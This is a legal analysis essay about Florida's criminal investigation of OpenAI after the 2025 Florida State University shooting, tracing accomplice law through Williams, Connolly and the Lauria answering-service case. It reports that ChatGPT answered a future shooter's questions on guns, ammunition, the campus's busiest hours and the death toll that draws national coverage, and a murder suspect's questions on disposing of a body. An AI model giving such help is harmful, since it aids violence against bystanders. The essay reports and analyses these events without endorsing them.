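# The Legal Theory Behind Florida's Criminal Investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University Shooting

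## The shooting, the chat logs and the criminal investigation

In April 2026 James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. A year earlier a gunman had killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, of the shooting. Before the attack, Ikner and ChatGPT had discussed guns, ammunition and the hours when the campus was busiest. Uthmeier wants to establish whether ChatGPT's answers make OpenAI guilty of a crime.

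The theory starts from Florida Statutes section 777.011, under which anyone who commits a crime, or who aids, abets, counsels, hires or otherwise procures it, is a principal in the first degree. Someone who helps a shooter therefore faces the same punishment as the shooter. Familiar examples of such helpers, called accomplices, are getaway drivers and lookouts. *Uthmeier expands criminal AI investigation to USF murders* (Caputo, 2026) calls the investigation the first attempt in the country to hold an AI company's executives or designers criminally accountable for what their software does. No court has yet ruled on the theory, and as of early December 2026 Uthmeier appears to have charged neither OpenAI nor anyone who works there.

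### The attack and the case against Ikner

The shooting began just before lunchtime on Thursday, 17 April 2025, near the university's Student Union. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) describes the gunman walking in and out of buildings and green spaces while firing a handgun. Ikner is the stepson of a local sheriff's deputy, and investigators say the gun was his stepmother's former service weapon, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026). The two men who died were Robert Morales, 57, who coordinated campus dining, and Tiru Chabba, 45, a regional vice president of the food service company Aramark Collegiate Hospitality. Police shot Ikner, who survived.

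Reports differ on how many people the gunman wounded. Martin and Schneider, both writing for the Associated Press, give six. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026) gives five. National Public Radio's story on the investigation gives five in the version Michigan Public published, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, and six in the version WYSU (2026) published. An early PBS headline reporting a suspect in custody also gave five, so the lower number is probably a first count that some later stories kept.

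Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. Attempted murder requires no injury, so the charges do not establish how many people were injured. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial was to begin on 19 October 2026, but the Tallahassee television station WTXL reports a new date of 8 June 2027. Jack Campbell, the state attorney (the local prosecutor) in charge of the case, said the defence still had many issues to work through, including Ikner's mental status, and that his own office would need time to respond to any new experts. He said he would rather take the time now than risk trouble on appeal.

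Campbell's prosecution of Ikner and Uthmeier's investigation of OpenAI are run by separate offices, but the delay in the prosecution affects what the public can learn about the investigation. Campbell has confirmed that his file contains evidence about ChatGPT, but he has declined to discuss it before trial, according to WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats*. The conversations may therefore not be made public in full until the summer of 2027.

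### What Ikner asked and what ChatGPT answered

Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from officials' summaries. At a press conference in Tampa on 21 April 2026, Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on which gun to choose, which ammunition went with it, and whether the gun would be useful at short range. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026) reports that he also described answers about what time of day and where on campus a person would encounter the most people. According to Caputo, Ikner asked on the morning of the attack how to fire his guns and when the campus was busiest. He also asked how many deaths it takes to draw national media attention. Authorities say ChatGPT told him what makes the press cover an attack more heavily.

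Uthmeier called these exchanges "significant advice" in WKMG's *Florida’s probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI's spokeswoman called them factual responses to questions, with information that anyone could find in public sources. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because an answer giving a student union's busy hours can be word for word the same whether the person asking wants a quiet lunch or a crowd to shoot at. The surrounding conversation is what would make it advice to a killer. It therefore matters a great deal what Ikner had already typed when he asked about the crowds, and how close together his questions about guns and about people were. News accounts mostly list the topics, which leaves out their order and timing.

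More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in the case against Ikner, according to court filings cited by Michigan Public. The website AI Directory reports a much larger number, more than 13,000 messages in the year before the attack, which it attributes to court records by way of the New York Times. The figures are compatible because the larger one covers all the messages and the smaller one covers only those prosecutors think they may use. AI Directory is a weak source (it misstates the name of one of the people killed), so its figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

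If the total of 13,000 messages is roughly right, it helps both sides. The year's chats covered politics, past wars, relationships, suicide, weapons and school shootings. OpenAI could argue that 200 messages look like a plan only after someone who knows about the shooting has picked them out of 13,000. A prosecutor could reply that a year of conversation that kept returning to suicide and school shootings was itself a warning, and that the last questions came after all of it. Which argument is stronger depends partly on how much of the earlier conversation the software could draw on when it produced the later answers. Uthmeier's public summaries don't cover that technical question.

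Allegations in the civil lawsuits are even further from being evidence. Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT about the busiest times at the Student Union, which matches what the authorities have disclosed. She also says, "OpenAI knew this would happen." So far, only her word and her lawyers' support that claim. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's after learning of the shooting, then gave the information to the police. If that is correct, no employee had connected the messages with a planned attack in time to stop it.

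### From a first inquiry to a criminal investigation

Uthmeier first acted on 9 April 2026, when he posted on X demanding answers about OpenAI activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", as Fabbro (2026) reported that day in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Uthmeier's office would not say at the time whether the inquiry was civil or criminal, according to the Washington Examiner. Later reports describe it as civil.

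The criminal investigation followed twelve days later. Prosecutors from the Office of Statewide Prosecution, part of the attorney general's office, had already made an initial review of the chat logs, and the unit sent OpenAI subpoenas, mainly for its policies and training materials on users who threaten harm. At the press conference in Tampa, Uthmeier said that if a person had been answering Ikner from the other end of the screen, his office "would be charging them with murder". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports his legal reasoning at length: whoever aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal in the first degree, so a person in the chatbot's place would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder. The Florida Attorney General's Office's written announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into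 OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), states slightly more cautiously that a person who helps "may be considered" a principal.

He was far less sure about OpenAI than about the hypothetical person, saying that his office was in "uncharted territory" and acknowledging that he did not know whether the company had any criminal liability. His remark about the person on the other end of the screen has been repeated more widely than that admission. The remark is about a hypothetical person, though it is easily misheard as a claim that OpenAI is guilty of murder. To hold OpenAI liable on the same reasoning, a prosecutor has to show that the company, or somebody in it, did what the hypothetical person did and had the same state of mind.

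On 27 April Uthmeier extended the investigation to a second case. Two doctoral students at the University of South Florida in Tampa, Zimal Limon and Nahida Bristy, both 27, had gone missing on or about 16 April. Prosecutors charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with two counts of first-degree murder with a weapon, and filed extracts from his conversations with ChatGPT to keep him in jail before trial. According to Caputo's summary of the filings, he asked about disposing of a body, a car's identification number, and whether neighbours would hear his gun. When Uthmeier announced the extension, his office was still deciding whether to subpoena OpenAI about this case as well.

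The Tampa case resembles the Tallahassee one, as Caputo notes, but the timing of the conversations complicates the theory of aiding and abetting. They began three days before the students disappeared and ended only hours before Limon's body was discovered, so some of them probably came after the killings. Help given after a murder is complete cannot make the helper a party to it. That is a separate and lesser offence, accessory after the fact. Only the messages sent before the killings could support the charge that Uthmeier described in April.

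Uthmeier also filed a civil suit on behalf of the state on 1 June 2026, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. These are consumer protection claims, which do not require proof that anyone abetted a murder. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported that the attorney general was trying in July to return the suit from federal court to a state court in Highlands County. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported his success on 10 September.

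On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed legislation that would create criminal penalties for corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026), *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. On 28 September he asked the court in Highlands County for an injunction that would bind OpenAI while the civil suit goes on. He wants the judge to stop the company from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Because the request is part of the civil suit, a ruling on it would not decide any question about murder.

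On 29 September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal investigation as an inquiry into possible criminal charges. Between then and early December, no reports seem to have appeared of a charge, a grand jury hearing the matter, or a decision to close the investigation. A grand jury's involvement would be significant because Florida's constitution requires a grand jury indictment before anyone stands trial for a capital crime, such as first-degree murder. News reports about Uthmeier during the autumn did mention a Florida grand jury, but it was examining his own part in an unrelated political scandal over Hope Florida.

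Uthmeier kept his office despite that scandal. Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed him to fill a vacancy, and on 3 November 2026 he won election to the post against Jose Javier Rodriguez, a Democratic former state senator (Payne, 2026, *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*). The new term is four years, so the official who opened the investigation will probably also decide how it ends, and he need not decide before Ikner's trial.

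### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A prosecutor must ordinarily prove both a criminal act and a culpable mental state. The gunman's act was the shooting, and an accomplice's act would be helping him. Failing to act is rarely a crime unless the law imposes a duty to act, so it matters whether OpenAI is accused of giving answers through its product or of not calling the police.

The other half is mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the particular crime requires. American lawyers usually rank the possible states of mind by how blameworthy they are. Suppose the porter of an apartment block gives a stranger the spare key to a tenant's flat, and the stranger robs it.

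- The porter acts with purpose if he wants the robbery to happen, perhaps because he dislikes the tenant.
- He acts with knowledge if the stranger has told him about the plan and he hands over the key anyway, not caring how things turn out.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The porter has noticed the crowbar and the questions about when the tenant goes out, suspects what is coming, and shrugs.
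- With criminal negligence the thought never crosses his mind, though it would have crossed the mind of any reasonable porter, and his failure to see it is far worse than an everyday lapse.

The key, the robbery and the tenant's loss are the same in every version, but the porter's guilt depends on his state of mind. At the most culpable level, he is plainly the robber's accomplice. At lower levels, he may be guilty of something less, or of nothing. Florida has its own standard near the bottom of this scale, culpable negligence, which means a gross disregard for human life, well beyond ordinary carelessness. It can support a manslaughter conviction where nobody meant to kill.

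In remarks carried by Michigan Public, Uthmeier said his investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". What people knew concerns knowledge, and what they should have done concerns negligence. He also spoke of individuals who knew that tragic events of this type might take place and who "still turned to profit", which is close to a textbook case of recklessness. He did not suggest in those remarks that anyone at OpenAI wanted students to die, which would be purpose. These states of mind do not obviously match the charge he described at the same press conference, principal in first-degree murder, because the law of accomplices ordinarily requires an intent to help the crime along.

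The legal theory also has to specify what OpenAI knew. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count. A company with that many users can be practically certain that some of them will plan violence, much as a carmaker can be certain that some buyers will drive drunk. Knowing that Ikner was planning a shooting at the Student Union is different, and only that knowledge resembles the knowledge of the porter who has heard the plan. An attack in British Columbia in February 2026, in which eight people died, shows what such specific knowledge might look like at an AI company. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's posts months earlier, and employees who reviewed them were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police before the company decided against it. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it found the account after the shooting.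 Knowledge gained then would not count, because the guilty state of mind must exist when the help is given.

The state must prove all of this beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard in American law. A plaintiff such as Joshi generally needs to show only that her claims are more likely true than not. Jurors could therefore consistently find against OpenAI in a civil trial and acquit it in a criminal one, based on the same 200 messages.

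Prosecutors could charge OpenAI but not ChatGPT, which is a product and has no legal standing to be charged, tried or fined. The law treats a corporation as a person, and charging corporations with crimes is not new, according to Law360. A court can fine a company but cannot imprison it. Prosecutors could also charge individual executives or engineers, who can go to prison, but they would then have to prove what each of those people did and thought.

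Either way, prosecutors face a difficulty that would not arise if a person had answered Ikner. That person would have read his questions, understood them and typed the replies, so prosecutors could look to one person for both the act and the state of mind. At OpenAI, software produced the replies, and the people whose state of mind the law can examine had not, according to the company, singled out the conversation before the shooting.

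## Florida's law on people who help a murder: Connolly v. State

Uthmeier says he would charge a person in ChatGPT's place with murder. That is a claim about Florida's ordinary law of accomplices, and one statute and a handful of cases are enough to judge it. In the case closest to his theory, *Connolly v. State*, an FBI agent in Boston was convicted of a murder in Florida largely because of what he told two gangsters.

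### The words of section 777.011

The Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2024) gives the text of the statute, which is a single sentence. It covers "whoever" commits an offence or "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures such offense to be committed". "Whoever" is broad enough to include anyone the state can prosecute, including companies. Roughly, to aid is to help, to abet is to encourage, to counsel is to advise, and to procure is to bring about.

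The helper is guilty only if someone commits the offence or attempts it. By contrast, a person who commands, encourages, hires or requests someone to break the law commits solicitation even if the other person does nothing, under a neighbouring section printed in the Florida Senate's *Principal; Accessory; Attempt; Solicitation; Conspiracy* (2022). Section 777.011 does not require the helper to be at the scene, or even "constructively present", which means waiting close enough to help, as a lookout does. Neither requirement would be an obstacle for a prosecutor in the Tallahassee case, because two people died and the help could have come from any distance.

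Uthmeier shortens the statute's list of verbs. In his spoken version, which Law360 quoted, and in the Florida Attorney General's Office's written release, the law applies to anyone who aids, abets or counsels someone in the commission of a crime. He leaves out "hires," which doesn't matter here because nobody suggests that OpenAI hired Ikner. He also leaves out "or otherwise procures such offense to be committed," which may matter more. In everyday English, "otherwise" refers back to the words before it. If a law punished anyone who "begs, borrows or otherwise obtains" a password, begging and borrowing would be two ways of obtaining one, and someone who begged for a password but didn't get it would not have broken the law. Read the same way, section 777.011 applies only to helpers who bring a crime about, and a person who answers a question from a man already set on killing has not done that.

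Under the opposite reading, the closing phrase is a catch-all at the end of a list of separate verbs. Help that merely makes a crime easier is then enough for liability, and Uthmeier's paraphrase is harmless.

*Denise Williams vs State of Florida* (2020), from the Florida First District Court of Appeal, traces the history of this odd grammar back to English common law. Until 1957, Florida had one provision for a person who aided in the commission of a felony and another for a person who "counsels, hires or otherwise procures a felony to be committed". The second covered the accessory before the fact, meaning someone who set a crime going but stayed away while others carried it out. In 1957 the legislature combined the two provisions, declaring that the old distinctions served no useful purpose. So the phrase "otherwise procures" originally belonged with "counsels" and "hires", not with "aids".

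The judges in Williams's case kept the old groupings. Someone who counsels a crime must be "the instigator, the promotor, the goader, or the push behind the crime". Someone who aids or abets it must help or encourage while the crime is under way, but can do so from any distance. The judges gave the example of a man who had directed a home-invasion robbery through a 39-minute mobile phone call. They also rejected the argument that words alone can never be enough, so having only typed would not be a defense.

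For a year or more, Denise Williams and her lover, Brian Winchester, discussed ways of killing her husband, Mike. She turned down plans that seemed too risky, liked the idea of a hunting accident, and agreed to arrange an alibi for herself and make sure that Mike went. In December 2000 Winchester took him duck hunting, pushed him out of the boat and, when he failed to drown, shot him. A jury in Leon County, which contains Tallahassee, convicted her of first-degree murder. The appeal judges accepted that she had intended the killing, but they reversed that conviction because in their view she had neither driven the plan nor helped Winchester carry it out. They upheld only her conviction for conspiracy, a crime based on the agreement itself.

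In March 2021 the court withdrew this opinion and issued another with the same result, but it changed the wording on help during the crime in a way that could matter to OpenAI. In 2020 the judges had looked for help given to Winchester "at the time he actually was committing the offense". In the replacement, they looked for help given "as the scheme to murder Mike unfolded" (quoted in Polin, 2021, *Case Law Update*). Under the earlier wording, ChatGPT's answers would probably have had to reach Ikner during the shooting, but under the later wording, answers from the same morning might count, because a scheme can unfold over hours or days.

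Uthmeier's office challenged this decision in 2021, when it asked the Florida Supreme Court to review the case under his predecessor, Ashley Moody. In *Jurisdictional Brief of Petitioner*, Moody, Pate and Hoffman (2021) argued that the legislature had abolished these distinctions and that anyone who helps to plan a murder is a principal to it. They cited a woman who devised a robbery for her daughter and an accomplice to carry out, and a man who planned another robbery with a partner. Neither was present at the robbery, but both were liable for murder when the robbers killed someone. However, every helper in the brief's examples had joined a criminal plan. Even if the office's broad reading is right, it does not cover a person who answers questions without joining such a plan.

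Later in 2021, a different panel of the First District used another method to interpret the verbs. In *Candie Lynn Walker vs State of Florida*, Judge Long (2021) relied on the 1951 edition of Black's Law Dictionary, which defines counsel as advice about a proposed course of conduct. Walker wanted her ex-husband's new girlfriend dead. She persuaded her daughter to kill the woman, gave her a disguise and, by the daughter's account, threatened to ground her if she refused. The daughter attacked the woman with a machete, but the woman survived. Long found that Walker had both counselled and procured the attack, which made her guilty of attempted first-degree murder. Because she had done both, the case does not settle whether counselling alone would be enough. The same dictionary entry describes the person who counsels as someone who "by his will contributed to it", which implies that the person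 wanted the crime to happen.

When Florida's district appeal courts disagree, trial judges follow the court of their own district, and Tallahassee is in the First District. A judge there would therefore start from Williams, under which Uthmeier's omission somewhat weakens the argument based on "counsels" but hardly affects the one based on "aids". "Counsels" looks like his weakest verb, even though it sounds natural for a chatbot, because nothing that officials have disclosed shows ChatGPT urging Ikner to attack anyone. A better case would rest on "aids" and on the answers ChatGPT gave on the last morning.

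### Intent and help: what jurors must find

Florida judges read jurors a standard instruction on principals, which the Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes, v. State of Florida* (2013) sets out beside the statute. Jurors must find that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to, and did, "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the other person to commit or attempt the crime.

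The instruction requires both that the defendant intended the crime to happen and that the defendant intended the act to help it happen. Suppose a librarian hates the university and would be glad to see it attacked. A visitor asks for a campus map, and she gives him one, as she does for everybody, without knowing what he plans. Her act helped him, but she is not guilty under the instruction because she did not give him the map in order to help an attack.

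The help must also have reached the criminal and assisted or encouraged him. The instruction doesn't require proof that the crime would have failed without it. Still, a prosecutor would want evidence that Ikner used the answers, for example that he chose the time of the shooting after reading when the Student Union filled up. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a student at the university would have known when it was busy without asking.

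Uthmeier complains that ChatGPT gave "significant advice", but "advise" in the instruction covers only advice to commit the crime. Telling a man which ammunition fits his gun is advice in the ordinary sense, but it isn't advice to shoot anyone. It could count as assistance if the person giving it meant it to assist.

Hayes himself made a narrower argument, that the jury instruction misstated the law by using too strong a verb. Under the instruction, a helper who meets the conditions "must be treated" as if he had committed the crime, but under the statute a principal "may be charged, convicted, and punished as such". The judges disagreed. They said that anyone who fits the definition is a principal, and that "may" merely introduces the consequences. Prosecutors can choose whom to charge, but jurors have no intermediate category for a company that was somewhat involved.

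Both requirements are still law. In an appeal collected in Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025* (2025), judges restated them, cited Williams, and found that the state had presented no evidence of either against a defendant named Penny. He had asked the trial judge to acquit him as soon as the prosecution finished its case. OpenAI could make the same request, so without evidence of intent, the case might end before the jury deliberates, even if there is plenty of evidence about the answers.

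### John Connolly and the murder of John Callahan

*Connolly* is the best precedent for treating information as a contribution to murder. The majority opinion, *Connolly, Jr. v. State* (2015), describes an agent in the FBI's Boston office who recruited the gangsters James "Whitey" Bulger and Stephen Flemmi as informants in 1975. He was soon informing for them too, in return for large sums of money. In 1976 he warned them that another informant, Richard Castucci, had told the FBI where two of the gang's fugitives were hiding, and the gang murdered Castucci. Some years later he warned them that a gang member, Brian Halloran, was talking to the FBI about the murder of a businessman, Roger Wheeler, and the gang murdered Halloran as well.

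In 1982 Connolly learned that the FBI was looking for John Callahan, who had asked the gang to kill Wheeler. He told Bulger and Flemmi that Callahan would probably cooperate and implicate them, and suggested that they get their hit man, John Martorano, to "handle it". They met Martorano and then told Connolly that Callahan would be taken care of. Flemmi testified that Connolly clearly understood this to mean that Callahan would be killed. On 31 July Martorano met Callahan at Fort Lauderdale airport, shot him in the back of the head, and left him in the boot of a car at Miami airport. Connolly was 1,500 miles away, according to WBUR's *Appeals Court Upholds Ex-FBI Agent's Murder Conviction In Case Connected To Bulger* (2015). He had already prepared false reports giving Bulger and Flemmi alibis for the killing, and others hinting that Callahan had fallen out with Cuban drug dealers.

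On its own, the fact that the FBI wants to question a businessman is as harmless as the busy hours of a student union. Connolly's situation made it deadly. He had seen what the gang did to Castucci and Halloran after similar warnings, and he expected Callahan's evidence to send him to prison along with the others. He also proposed the hit man. The judges wrote that he knew he was "signing a death warrant".

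ChatGPT's answers resemble Connolly's warnings in that both gave a killer useful information before the killing. The comparison helps Uthmeier because it shows that a person can be guilty of murder for supplying information from a distance. But Connolly knew the victim's name and what would happen to him, and wanted it to happen. Uthmeier has not disclosed evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any such knowledge or intent. Connolly's information was also confidential, which made it harder to get elsewhere, whereas OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers were available in public sources.

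The state charged Connolly with first-degree premeditated murder and conspiracy, but in November 2008 the jury convicted him only of second-degree murder with a firearm. He was sentenced to 40 years, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami appeals court upholds murder conviction for ex-Boston FBI agent*. The appeal was about the firearm, because the law in force in 1982 gave the state four years to prosecute ordinary second-degree murder, and it had waited more than twenty. Carrying a gun during the crime raised the offence to a life felony, which had no time limit. Connolly had worn his own gun at his meetings with Bulger and Flemmi. In 2014 a panel of three judges decided that this was not enough to make the crime a life felony and threw out the conviction. The full Third District Court of Appeal, in Miami, restored it by six votes to four in July 2015.

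The majority needed section 777.011 to explain why a gun in Boston counted towards a murder in Florida, and they read it broadly. They wrote that since 1957 it has made no difference whether a person hires the hit man, keeps lookout, supplies the gun or pulls the trigger, and that Connolly would have been a principal even if he had only taken part in planning. These passages fit Uthmeier's theory well, but he should not rely heavily on them. Connolly did not dispute that the evidence proved second-degree murder, so the judges never had to decide how little help would be enough. The remark about planning is also hard to reconcile with the First District's decision to clear Denise Williams of murder, and a Tallahassee judge would have to follow the First District.

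### Degrees of murder

First-degree murder in Florida is mainly premeditated murder, in which the killer decided beforehand to kill. It is punishable by death or life imprisonment. A killing during certain felonies listed in the law, such as robbery, can also be first-degree murder, but an accomplice who expected nobody to die must still have intended the felony. Florida also has third-degree murder, which covers unintended killings during felonies not on that list.

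Second-degree murder does not require a plan to kill any particular person. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires an act that is "imminently dangerous to another" and shows "a depraved mind regardless of human life". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The instruction to Connolly's jury shows that "depraved mind" requires much more than extreme carelessness, so a company that put profit before safety would not necessarily qualify. A person of ordinary judgment would have to know that the act was reasonably certain to kill or seriously injure someone. The act would also have to come from "ill will, hatred, spite or an evil intent", and by its nature indicate indifference to human life.

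This gives prosecutors a possible way around the accomplice statute, section 777.011. The *Connolly* majority thought that Connolly could have been guilty of second-degree murder without that statute, because his own dangerous and malicious acts had led to Callahan's death. Prosecutors who took that route would not have to prove an intent to kill, but they would have to prove malice and near certainty of serious harm. Uthmeier's remark about people at OpenAI who "still turned to profit" describes greed, which isn't obviously hatred or spite. "Evil intent" is a looser phrase, and a determined prosecutor would probably argue that it covers greed.

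Connolly's conviction also shows that a helper can be guilty of a lesser degree of murder than the one the group was charged with. Connolly and the men indicted with him all faced the same count of first-degree murder, but his jury, which considered his case separately, convicted him of second-degree murder. A person in ChatGPT's place would therefore not be guilty of first-degree murder just because Ikner was.

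### Putting a person in ChatGPT's place

Suppose a stranger, rather than ChatGPT, had spent a year answering Ikner's messages about politics, relationships, old wars and occasionally guns, without ever realizing that Ikner was planning a shooting. On the last morning, Ikner asked when the Student Union was busiest, and the stranger told him. The answer might have been very useful to Ikner, but the stranger would not be guilty of murder in any degree. He had no conscious intent that anyone should die, and no person of ordinary judgment would know that an isolated answer about when a building is busiest was reasonably certain to kill.

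The friend might instead have begun to suspect a plan. He remembers the talk of suicide and school shootings, and he has noticed the questions about ammunition and about how many deaths it takes to draw national coverage. When he is asked about crowds, he has some idea of where the question is leading, but he answers it anyway. Prosecutors might well charge him with murder, because jurors can infer what people wanted from what they knew and did. But if the jurors conclude that he merely suspected, they cannot find the conscious intent needed to make him a principal. They also cannot convict him of second-degree murder as his own crime unless they find ill will or something close to it. Manslaughter through culpable negligence has a lower threshold, so he might be guilty of that.

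The third man is a friend who knows Ikner's whole plan and wants it to succeed. On the morning of the attack, he tells Ikner that noon would be best because the building will be full. He is a principal in first-degree murder and faces the same penalties as Ikner, death or life in prison. Even here, one could argue under Williams that timing matters. If he had only agreed months earlier that an attack was a fine idea, and then said nothing more, a Tallahassee court might convict him only of conspiracy. If he had talked Ikner into it, he would be guilty of the murders however early he did so, as Candie Walker was guilty of her daughter's attack.

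Only the last of the three men is clearly guilty of murder, and Uthmeier has never said which of them he has in mind. After making the comparison, he said that ChatGPT's being a chatbot "does not mean that there is not criminal culpability" (WUFT, 2026). He is right that this doesn't rule out culpability, since a company can be held responsible for harm it does through a product, but his point doesn't show that anyone wanted the shooting to happen.

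I suspect the comparison persuades people because it is hard to imagine a person reading all those messages without understanding them. Once we assume that this imagined person understood the plan, we easily assume that he also had a guilty intent.

If OpenAI's account is right, it had no such reader before the attack, so there would be nobody about whom a jury could draw that inference. The comparison therefore assumes the intent that prosecutors would have to prove. Legal scholars similarly told Politico in April that they expected a criminal case to be much harder than the civil ones, with criminal intent a key obstacle, according to a newsletter item reposted by the blogger Currier.

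Uthmeier's subpoenas suggest that his prosecutors know this. Besides policies, the Florida Attorney General's Office demanded a list of the employees working on ChatGPT and organisation charts naming OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Those documents could help investigators identify who made decisions about dangerous conversations. The policies and charts may well show what those people foresaw, but they are unlikely to show that anyone hoped for an attack.

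A friend who is certain the attack will happen, doesn't want it to, and answers anyway is harder to classify than any of the three men. He lacks the necessary intent under the plain words of the jury instruction, but jurors may decide that a man who knowingly helps a killer must have wanted the killing. Courts have faced the same problem in cases about businesses that knew what their customers were doing and kept serving them.

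## Helping a crime knowingly without wanting it: the answering-service, FedEx and Backpage cases

A shopkeeper who knows a customer will use a purchase to commit a crime, and sells to him at the usual price, is like the friend who is sure an attack is coming, dislikes the idea and helps anyway. American judges usually refuse to treat that shopkeeper as an accomplice, but they have been less certain when the crime is very serious, as it would be in any case about the Tallahassee shooting.

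### Lauria's answering service

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles, which took messages for its subscribers. Early in 1965 the police were investigating three prostitutes who used it. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) describes how a policewoman, Stella Weeks, signed up and hinted broadly that she was a prostitute too. The office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get". When the police arrested Lauria that April, he protested that a rival service had 60 to 70 prostitutes as subscribers and he had only nine or ten. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He knew that one of the three women was a prostitute because he had been her customer.

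A grand jury indicted Lauria and the women for conspiracy to commit prostitution, so prosecutors had to show that he had agreed to join the women's business, not merely sold them a service. The trial judge threw out the indictment, and the appeal judges agreed. They accepted that Lauria knew the women used his service for prostitution, but they found too little evidence that he intended to help them.

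Justice Fleming, who wrote the opinion, reviewed older cases in which courts had inferred a supplier's intent from his knowledge. In some, the supplier had a stake in the crime, like the Englishman who let a room to a prostitute at a grossly inflated rent. In others, the product or service had no honest use, such as marked cards made for casinos or a racing wire service that only illegal bookmakers needed. Courts had also inferred intent from the sheer quantity sold. Lauria charged his ordinary rates for a service that nurses and nightclub entertainers might also want, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes.

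The same tests would favour OpenAI. Nobody suggests that it charged Ikner extra, and people have many legitimate reasons to ask when a student union is busy. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) makes this argument about the Florida investigation. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist who has represented a mass shooter, expects ChatGPT's developers to have a defence much like Lauria's, because they have no stake in their users' crimes and no desire to assist them.

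She leaves out the part of the opinion that is most dangerous for OpenAI. The judges confined their ruling to misdemeanours, or minor offences, which then included prostitution. For serious crimes, they thought that knowledge might take the place of intent. They mentioned an English supplier convicted of selling cutting equipment to a man he knew would use it to break into a bank. They also imagined a petrol seller who knows that his customer is making Molotov cocktails for terrorists, and an answering service whose owner knows that extortionists are using it to collect a ransom. They wrote that such people might be chargeable "on knowledge alone". They left open whether this holds for every felony, but their final rule allows a court to infer a knowing supplier's intent from "the aggravated nature of the crime itself".

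Few crimes are more aggravated than a university shooting, so under *Lauria* a jury could probably convict the friend who is certain of the attack and answers anyway, even if he is sorry about it. The argument over OpenAI would then be about what the company knew rather than what it wanted. The judges had in mind a demanding kind of knowledge, which they called "positive knowledge". The petrol seller has it because he knows what this customer will do with this can of petrol. OpenAI's general awareness that some users will plan violence is more like a petrol company's awareness that arsonists exist.

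Sheppard believes that Ikner "had made his intentions clear" to ChatGPT. She says that on the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university and when the Student Union was busiest. A person who read those two questions together would be close to the petrol seller's position. OpenAI still replies that no person read them until after the attack.

The California Court of Appeal also decided a companion case, *People v. Roy*, about another answering service. Its owner, Theresa Roy, advised Weeks, the same policewoman, not to get greedy and to check her customers' references, since a fee of $50 or $100 was not worth three months in jail. The judges said this advice alone would not have made Roy a conspirator. But she had also put Weeks in touch with a prostitute who had customers to spare, so they reinstated the indictment, with one judge dissenting. They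 added that it would not matter if Roy had acted out of kindness and expected no profit.

OpenAI could cite the remark about advice, since Roy's tips were at least as helpful to a criminal as a list of busy hours. But it would also have to address *Lauria*, in which the same judges called a supplier's advice on using his goods illegally the simplest kind of proof of intent. The two statements are consistent if general precautions are treated differently from help with a particular crime. By that measure, "the building is fullest at noon" is worse than anything Roy said about references, provided the speaker knows why the other person is asking.

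### FedEx and the online pharmacies

Nearly fifty years later, federal prosecutors tried to convict FedEx of helping its customers commit crimes. A grand jury in San Francisco indicted the company in July 2014 for delivering drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. KQED (2014) reported that eleven of the fifteen counts were for distributing controlled drugs. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with conspiracy.

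The allegations against FedEx looked damaging. The Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement, *FedEx Indicted For Its Role In Distributing Controlled Substances And Prescription Drugs* (2014), describes warnings from federal agencies and members of Congress going back to 2004. Couriers in Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia allegedly told their managers that people were stopping trucks on the road to demand pills, and that some delivery addresses were car parks or vacant houses where several carloads of people sat waiting. FedEx allegedly responded by holding the problem packages at its stations for customers to collect. Prosecutors also said FedEx kept serving two pharmacy organisations after its employees knew that people who ran them had been arrested and convicted.

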